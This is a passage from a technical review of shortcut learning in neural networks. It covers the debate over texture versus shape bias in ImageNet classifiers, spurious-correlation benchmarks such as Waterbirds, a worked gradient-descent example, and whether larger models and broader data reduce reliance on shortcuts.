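Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 photographs of textures. This gave them 1,280 pictures covering 16 categories. All four networks in the study had classified the original photographs correctly, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

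Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks chose among the same categories. The score, called *shape bias*, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When people named one of the two categories in a picture, they chose the one that had supplied the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 therefore chose the category that had supplied the texture nearly four times out of five.

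To test whether the training data caused the bias towards texture, Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The labels stayed the same, but texture no longer helped to predict them. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design did not force it to use texture.

Ordinary ImageNet gives a network little reason to rely on anything but texture. Geirhos and colleagues asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Networks that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels across put the right label among their five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 10.0% of stylised ones. On the same measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on stylised pictures. Relying on texture fits the definition of a shortcut,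 and Geirhos and colleagues used that word.

### What changed the score

The texture bias came partly from how people trained the networks. Standard training uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and a small crop often cuts off the object's outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then tried random crops covering at least 64% of the photograph and added colour distortion, blur and noise. Strong versions of these changes raised shape bias to 55.2%, and longer training raised it to 62.2%. The photographs and labels were the same throughout. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have picked the one with the stronger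 texture bias.

Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to sort pictures with conflicting shapes and textures by one or the other, and the networks learned to sort by shape at least as easily as by texture. In networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, the later layers held more information about shape than the final answers reflected, so a network with a low shape bias may still have learned about shape.

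Some much larger models scored closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a score of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer. This type of network divides a picture into patches and can relate every patch to every other. ViT-22B also learned from about four billion images, so its score doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, and CLIP, which supplies the image-processing part of many of them, scored about 60%. Rewording the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named either the shape or the texture. Instructions affect people's answers too, although participants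 whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape and report the texture still gave the shape in about 70% of the answers that counted. The score therefore depends on the question as well as on what the person or model has learned.

Researchers still use the test and still find texture bias in small networks. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks classified mostly by texture, and adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between texture and shape also varies greatly between kinds of object, which a single average does not show.

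### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the test itself. They had three criticisms of its pictures and response buttons:

- The texture cue was not purely texture. It also carried colour and pieces of outline, so a network that appeared to follow texture might have been following those.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from the whole picture, so the texture category had more area in its favour.
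- The buttons that people clicked showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

A control experiment in the original study supports the point about the background. Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the surroundings white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these pictures, though people still favoured shape. The researchers thought these results were harder to interpret because the pictures did not separate shape from texture as clearly.

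Burgert and colleagues also objected to pitting shape against texture at all. They removed most of one feature from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them confidently.

The researchers cut each photograph into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, meaning the overall arrangement of an object. Using 36 smaller squares also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names on the buttons instead of icons, and each saw only one version of any photograph.

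The results are *relative accuracies*, meaning accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. A low figure means the classifier depended heavily on what the alteration removed.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
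| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional network | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have detected this reliance. Shuffling also hurt people's accuracy the most, though far less than it hurt the network's. With modern training, the same network kept 62% after shuffling, so much of its weakness came from the training procedure. EfficientNet, a newer network, kept only 24%, which shows that newer networks don't necessarily share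 this improvement.

The scoring rule slightly exaggerates the gap. A network's answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, while people picked a category. When Burgert and colleagues counted the network's top answer instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% with local shape disrupted, still less than half the human figure.

The result held across most categories, with 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes depending more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which people might also recognise by their pattern. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. Texture is not necessarily a shortcut in those fields, because the look of the surface may be what makes a label such as "farmland" correct.

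### Replies in 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged this directly in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, arguing that shuffling and smoothing damage images unequally. If a shuffled photograph contains less information about its category than a smoothed one, a classifier may do worse on the shuffled one, whichever feature it relies on.

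Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated the damage from each alteration without using the networks. From a fixed set of hand-designed image features, they computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is 1 − J(altered) / J(original), which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which supports the original claim about texture.

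This doesn't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues used different alterations and also matched the damage, and either change could explain why their result differs from Burgert's. Blurring also removes some shape. In checks by Burgert and colleagues, it preserved 66% of a combined measure of shape, compared with 80% for a filter like the one they used. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, photographs and hand-designed features they studied.

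Other criticism concerns the original pictures and the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the categories that the pictures' shapes and textures came from. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have given few texture answers in 2018 partly because they could not recognize many of the textures.

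The score also leaves out how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their usual labels, the networks named the shape category in 4% of the pictures and the texture category in 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. Storing a network's values less precisely raised its shape bias but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet.

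Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from pictures that show only a shape or only a texture. For each picture, they find the rank r that the network gives the correct label, then average 1/r separately for the shape pictures and the texture pictures. For ResNet-50, texture's share of the sum of the two averages was 0.49, or almost half, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. But the shapes come from ten categories and the textures from ten others, so this balance may partly reflect how easy each set of categories is to recognise.

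*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) compared people with recent vision-language models on seven other conflicts between cues. The closest to shape against texture combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, while the four models for which the study gives detailed results did so between 42% and 60% of the time. On other conflicts the models differed from one another, sometimes in unexpected directions. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, people chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B chose it 93.4% of the time. These models don't simply share the texture bias reported in 2018, but they still differ from people in which cues they follow.

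### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a classifier prefers when two cues disagree, while removing a feature measures how much the classifier's accuracy relies on it. Suppose a classifier can recognise a cat from either its fur or its ears, and gives slightly more weight to fur. It could follow the fur in every conflicting picture and have a shape bias of zero, but it might lose no accuracy on ordinary photographs if a filter removed the fur, because the ears would be enough. A network can therefore prefer texture without relying on it, and the 2018 scores could be accurate even if the explanation people drew from them was wrong.

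The underdetermination claim also applies when researchers infer a network's concept from its answers. The answers to the 1,280 pictures fitted the rule "go by texture", but they also fitted rules based on small pieces of outline or on whichever category covered more of the picture. Researchers needed new pictures to tell these rules apart, just as separating two concepts of a smile requires an example that fits only one of them. Each new test also relies on assumptions about what counts as shape and how much of it an alteration removes.

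The test accounts for only part of the reported gap between people and networks. When Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words and removed the competition between cues, people still kept 76% of their accuracy under one alteration, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. This still supports the mismatch claim about this network and its training. It is weaker evidence about image classifiers in general, because CLIP nearly matched people under all four alterations. But similar losses of accuracy do not prove that CLIP and people use the same rule.

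## Why does training favour the shortcut?

The classifier in the husky experiment could have fitted the same 20 photographs by using the animals' faces, but it used the snow behind the wolves. The reason lies in how training arrives at one rule rather than another.

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. A network's adjustable values, called weights, start at zero or at small random numbers. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and each training step changes every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training quickly increases the network's reliance on a cue if a small increase improves the outputs for many examples at once, whether or not anyone intended the network to use that cue.

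### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that later studies of shortcuts often reuse. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The researchers deliberately created a spurious correlation by putting 95% of the training set's waterbirds on water and 95% of its landbirds on land. The label always matches the bird itself. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

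The researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on other photographs and trained it further on Waterbirds. After one pass through the training images, its average accuracy on the test images was 93.8%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations, was 6.7%. After 300 passes, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network seems to have relied heavily on the background at first and less later.

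Cues that occur naturally in the data produce similar gaps. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark, it was right 94.8% of the time on average but 41.1% in the group where it did worst.

### A worked example with two weights

A model with only two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Each image has a core feature, which always equals y, and a background feature, which equals 3y in 95% of images and −3y in the other 5%. The classifier computes

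score = w₁ × core feature + w₂ × background feature

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. Multiplying the score by y gives the image's *margin* m, which is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss for the image is log(1 + e^(−m)), so it is small when the margin is large.

To lower this loss, each matched image pushes the two weights in the direction (1, 3) and each mismatched image pushes them in the direction (1, −3). The strength of the push is 1/(1 + e^m). When both weights are zero, every margin is zero and every push has strength 0.5. The average push is therefore

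0.5 × [0.95 × (1, 3) + 0.05 × (1, −3)] = (0.5, 1.35).

These are the weights after one step of size 1. A matched image has a margin of 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55, and a mismatched one has 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the classifier gets 95% of all images right but every mismatched one wrong.

The core feature predicts the label perfectly, yet the background has received 2.7 times as much weight because its feature takes larger values, so a small change in its weight changes every score more. If the background feature were y or −y, without the factor of three, the first step would give weights of (0.5, 0.45) and the classifier would label every image correctly.

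On the second step, the matched images already have a large margin, so each pushes with a strength of only 0.01, while each mismatched image pushes with a strength of 0.97. The mismatched images now outweigh the matched ones despite being fewer, so the background weight begins to fall.

| Steps of size 1 | Core weight | Background weight | Matched images | Mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
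| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | right | wrong |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | right | right |
| Many more | keeps growing | settles near 0.49 | right | right |

Doubling both weights changes no sign, so only their ratio affects the answers. As the core weight grows, the background's share of the score shrinks towards zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when some linear rule fits every training example, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the *maximum-margin* solution, the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this result as identifying one solution among infinitely many that make no training errors. Here that solution is (1, 0), so the shortcut disappears in the long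 run. Soudry and colleagues also proved that the approach is very slow.

Without any mismatched images in the training set, the only requirement is w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are (0.1, 0.3). The weights (1, 0) also meet it, but their sum of squares is ten times as large. With (0.1, 0.3), a mismatched image has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it is misclassified. Longer training would not help, because every training image pushes the weights in the direction (1, 3) at every step.

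### How the shortcut survives the exceptions

A few exceptions and longer training do not always remove a shortcut, although the worked example suggests they would. Waterbirds has exceptions, and the ResNet-50 trained until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It still misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) raised this problem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, starting from the same kind of four-point example. They trained maximum-margin classifiers to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with an added feature for background colour. The digits alone were enough to fit the training set, but the more closely the colour matched the label in training, the worse the classifiers did on test images where the match was reversed. They traced the failure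 to imbalances that the correlation creates in the data, and proved that linear classifiers on such easy tasks don't use the cue without these imbalances.

The shortcut can survive when a model memorises noise, but the two-weight model has no noise to memorise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their examples had a core feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label in 90% of training examples, and 298 features of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

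This classifier used the shortcut for most examples and the noise for the exceptions. Suppose training adds one exception's noise values, multiplied by that exception's label, to the weights. That exception's margin rises by about 298, because each noise value is multiplied by itself, which makes every product positive. Any other example's margin typically moves only about 17 up or down, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. Training can therefore correct the exceptions one by one without giving up the shortcut. A new exception has different noise, so the correction doesn't carry over. In the test, accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% where it didn't.

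Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution does this when there are few enough exceptions, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise features. It can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. They also proved that a linear classifier in this task uses only the core feature if it has fewer features than examples and gives every example the same margin.

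Real networks are not linear, but Puli and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained neural networks on this task. Memorisation would explain how the ResNet-50 could fit all 56 waterbirds on land and still misclassify many new ones. It may also help explain why BERT kept using its word-overlap rule despite 261 sentence pairs that contradicted it.

### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, the background was easier to use because its values were larger. A cue can also be easier to use because it needs a simpler rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works except on polar bears, while a much more complicated rule based on shape works almost every time. Training tends to produce the simpler rule, and this tendency is called *simplicity bias*.

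They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature with all the positive examples at one end and all the negative ones at the other needs one piece. A feature on which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

They then made images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class had a zero above a car and the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard networks all reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs around at random did not change their accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance. The photographs could be learned, since a network trained on them alone got 95.4% right, but the networks did not use them when the digits were present.

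In artificial data, the bias towards simplicity even reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues combined one simple feature that was right 95% of the time with many complicated ones that were each right every time. Small networks learned only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. When the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same kind learned the complicated ones and got 100% right. The bias therefore lowered accuracy even on the ordinary test, which a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, would pass.

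This evidence comes from data that researchers designed to have one very simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies had to use partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in practical use. In ordinary photographs it is often unclear which of two features is simpler, so the theory doesn't yet predict which cue a large network will use.

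Neural networks have enough weights to memorise random labels, yet they usually find patterns that hold for new examples. Simplicity bias, a tendency towards simple rules, is also one of the main explanations for this. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often present the bias as a benefit for this reason, but argues that it can do harm when some groups of examples are harder for the network than others, even if the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcuts.

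### Gradient starvation

The worked example also shows why a network may never learn a second cue after it has learned the first. In the version without mismatched images, every example pushes the weights with strength 0.5 at the start. After one step of size 1, the margins are 5 and the strength has dropped to 0.007. The classifier already gets every example right, so each further step barely increases the weight of the core feature.

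*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory for networks trained on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model, they proved that strengthening one feature can reduce how much the network learns of another. They also trained a small network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used mainly the horizontal position. Without the shift, it used both directions and learned a curved boundary that followed the data better.

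They also tested a version of the handwritten digits in which the label was "low" or "high" and the digits were red or green. In training, the colour matched the label in 90% of the images from one source and 80% from another. In the test, it matched in only 10%. A network trained in the ordinary way got 91.1% right in training and 23.7% in the test. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems, because the experiment's designers had flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Shape alone could therefore be right at most 75% of the time, which made colour the better predictor in the training data. A learner that used every feature in proportion to its predictive value would also have relied on colour.

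Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment that separates the two situations. A network is trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can get perfect results on the book by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows. In their view, the harm is that the network stops learning once it has learned about the arrows, although the book contains everything it needs to learn chess. They see no harm in learning about the arrows in itself. They add that starvation can help when the dominant feature still holds in new data, because the network then ignores weaker features that might have led it to overfit.

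### Predictive cues and available cues

Snow, watermarks and word overlap were highly predictive in their training sets, and that alone could explain why a learner used them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how *predictive* a cue is (how reliably it indicates the label) from how *available* it is (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

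The experiments used generated data with two features and varied how predictive and how available the features were. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut was equally or less predictive, but multiplying its values made it more available, much as the factor of three does in the worked example. Each trained network was then compared with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which also makes some use of the shortcut. *Shortcut bias* is how much more the network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

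Linear models had little bias in these experiments, which limits what the worked example can show. Because the two features were noisy, no linear rule could fit every example, and there was a single best rule. A linear model reaches that rule if it trains for long enough, whatever the scale of the features. In the worked example, scale matters early in training or when the training set has no exceptions. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, nonlinear networks kept the bias after training, even when the shortcut was not perfectly correlated with the label.

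For very wide networks with one hidden layer and the common ReLU unit, they derived a formula for the trade-off. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ rises with its predictivity. μ is 1.28 for a core feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, so the formula implies that the shortcut would dominate once its scale was about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The derivation uses several approximations, so this figure illustrates the trade-off and does not predict the threshold in practical networks.

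Size is one thing that makes a feature of a picture more available. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was somewhat less predictive. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does. On pictures from Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each made networks better at classifying birds on the wrong background.

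They found the same kind of bias in a network trained on CelebA photographs that people had labelled as attractive or not. The more strongly smiling correlated with the "attractive" label in the training set, the more the network relied on the smile, and it did so more than the statistics justified. Smiling is therefore a highly available cue for this network, at least compared with whatever led people to call a face attractive.

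A cue can be easier to learn because its values are multiplied, because it covers more pixels or because it needs fewer cuts, and researchers have no single scale for comparing these. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and that any definition requires a comparison between features. Whether a network uses a cue depends on what else is in the data.

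### Equally accurate networks that differ

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks with the same design and the same data often learn different rules, so ease and predictivity don't fully determine what a network learns. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test.

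D'Amour and colleagues give an example with only two unknowns. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. A disease with β = 0.5 a day and D = 5 days grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.4 a day and D = 10 days, so early case counts don't show which disease is spreading. When they fitted such a model to early data from different starting values, some of the fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

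They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

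Language models varied in a similar way. The researchers trained BERT models with different seeds to score how similar two sentences are, then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models whose ordinary test scores all lay between 0.87 and 0.90. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, and the ordinary test did not detect this difference.

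D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution, as identifying the hospital did in pneumonia detection. In those cases, every well-trained model should share the defect. With underspecification, a model that uses the intended feature would score just as well, but the training procedure has no means of selecting it. Their results include both kinds of failure. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged only 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Changing the seed made little difference, so most of that failure has a cause that the copies share.

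### Raising the correlation step by step

Most studies of shortcuts compare a few training sets, but *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of a correlation in steps, using a cue that people hardly notice. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, leaves faint traces that depend on how strongly the software compresses the picture. The researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then saved every training image again, using the setting of its class with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At a probability of 0%, the setting carried no information about the class, and at 100% every image in a class had the same setting.

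To measure reliance on compression, they classified each test image by finding the training images that the network represented most similarly. They ran this test twice. In the first run, training images of the correct class were saved at the same compression setting as the test image, and those of other classes at a different one. In the second run, the settings were swapped. A network that did not rely on compression would score equally well in both runs, but the gap between the scores grew as the correlation rose. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely fell when the correlation was weak but fell clearly when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images saved with the same class settings as the training images.

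The networks also became better at distinguishing how an image had been resized and which make of camera had taken it, although the researchers had tied only compression to the classes. They seem to have learned to detect faint traces of image processing in general. At 0%, a network's representation predicted the compression setting only slightly better than chance, so the cue's availability alone was not enough for the network to retain it.

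Ordinary ImageNet has a weak, naturally occurring correlation of this kind. Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). A ResNet-50 trained on the unaltered images had a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two scores, so the natural shortcut exists but is small.

Camera settings gave a similar result. People tend to photograph football with longer lenses than they use for plots of land, so a picture's subject is correlated with the camera's settings. From about 40 million captioned web pictures with camera information, the researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million each. The association between topic and camera settings was 0.166 in the first set, 0.255 in the second, which was a random sample, and 0.396 in the third. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were consistently the most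 easily misled by the type of camera, and those trained on the set with the weakest tended to be the least misled. The results were less conclusive for how well the settings could be recovered from a network's representation. The comparison is also less controlled than the one with JPEG settings, because the three sets contained different pictures.

### What this means for the number of possible concepts

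Gradient descent does not pick at random from the 2^(2^65536) possible concepts for a small black-and-white image. Researchers disagree about whether counting arguments are useful for understanding trained networks, and the worked example shows why the count alone is a poor guide. In the version without mismatched images, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ > 0 fit the training set. A direction picked at random from those that fit would classify the mismatched images correctly about 20% of the time, but gradient descent starting from zero never does. If the background feature were a third of the size of the core feature instead of three times as large, a random choice would be right about 80% of the time and gradient descent would always be right.

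The same preference can therefore make a learner better or worse than chance at finding the intended concept. In the experiment with digits and photographs, the networks learned "zero or one" and ignored "car or truck". As in Yudkowsky's reversed tank story, this would have been right if the makers had wanted a digit reader. People also prefer simple rules and notice conspicuous features, which is presumably one reason classifiers so often do what their makers want. But people looking at Waterbirds images attend to the bird, and they do not see a photograph's compression setting.

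A preference for simple cues makes the mistake that Yudkowsky described somewhat more plausible. An upward curve below two dark spots might be enough to separate the smiles in his training set from the other pictures, and that rule is simpler than one that also requires a living human face. A network that had learned the simpler rule would accept a smiley, which consists of little more than the curve and the spots. However, photographs of smiles also show skin, teeth and the muscles around the eyes, and a network that relied on those would reject the smiley. Which cues would dominate depends on the pictures and the network.

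## Do larger models and broader data remove shortcuts?

Most of the networks described so far were small by 2026 standards, and each learned its task from one collection of examples. Newer models have many more weights and learn from far more varied data. If a newer model relies less on shortcuts, either change could be the reason. The size claim is about a larger network trained on the same examples, so only the effect of the added weights is relevant to it.

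### A larger network, the same pictures

The model with two weights could not memorise the exceptions to its shortcut, but a larger model can. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) measured how this affects the worst-performing group in CelebA and Waterbirds.

Sagawa and colleagues first gave the exceptions more influence. In ordinary training every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little effect beside thousands of matched images. They divided each image's loss by its group's share of the training set, which gave all four combinations of bird and background equal total weight. They then varied model size. For CelebA, they trained versions of one network that differed only in width, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took features from an existing network, combined them at random into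 1 to 10,000 new features, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

Larger models made fewer errors on average but more in the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while networks wide enough to fit every training image got more than 60% wrong. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features. Models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

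Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model must memorise under each rule. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so when they count heavily in training it has to find a rule that works for them too. A large model can fit every training image, either by classifying by the bird and memorising the images in which the bird is hard to make out, or by classifying by the background and memorising the birds on the wrong background. If the exceptions are few and the background is the clearer signal, using the background requires less memorising, and training tends to produce that rule. Experiments with 3,000 artificial examples support this account. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made it match the label only half the time, larger models did better than smaller ones in the worst group too.

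Increasing model size caused this harm only when training gave the exceptions extra weight. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Both results are consistent with the claim about size, since enlarging the models never removed the shortcut, but these models were tiny by current standards and learned from narrow data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ordinary training mathematically and proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on the cue and its error on data like the training data. Relying on the cue can therefore improve the ordinary test score, so a larger model may score better without relying on the cue any less.

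### 194 vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) reported a much larger comparison, of 194 publicly available relatives of CLIP with between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights. These models turn a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. To use one as a classifier, someone writes a few descriptions for each category, such as "a photo of a sedan car", and the model assigns each picture to the category with the most similar description. The models were not trained on the particular task, so any shortcut they used came from their general training on captioned web pictures.

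The first test, ImageNet, measured overall accuracy. The second, CelebA, measured worst-group accuracy with one spurious cue, since few of the men in it are blond. The third was UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues built for their Whac-A-Mole study. Each image is a composite of a city or country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model does well in the worst group only if it relies on neither the background nor the object.

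The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means the model with more weights, or more training examples, always scored higher, and 0 means there was no tendency either way.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group (one cue) | UrbanCars worst group (two cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

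Larger models recognised more ImageNet objects, but model size did not predict how well they resisted two cues at once. ImageNet accuracy also predicted it poorly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

These correlations don't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between models. To better isolate size, Sarridis and colleagues selected 11 sets of models that shared a design, training data and image settings and differed only in network size. In 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model, accuracy on ImageNet rose in 25, by 2.6 points on average. But worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

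The average fall of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size does harm. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one, and single changes ranged from a fall of 48 points to a rise of 35. With so much variation, the average could easily be chance. The comparisons do show that enlarging a network on the same data did not reliably make it resist the cues. The one fairly regular pattern was a fall of between 10 and 48 points from the "base" size to the "large" size in all five sets of models trained on WebLI, Google's collection of ten billion captioned pictures. In the two sets with a still larger model, that model regained part of the loss.

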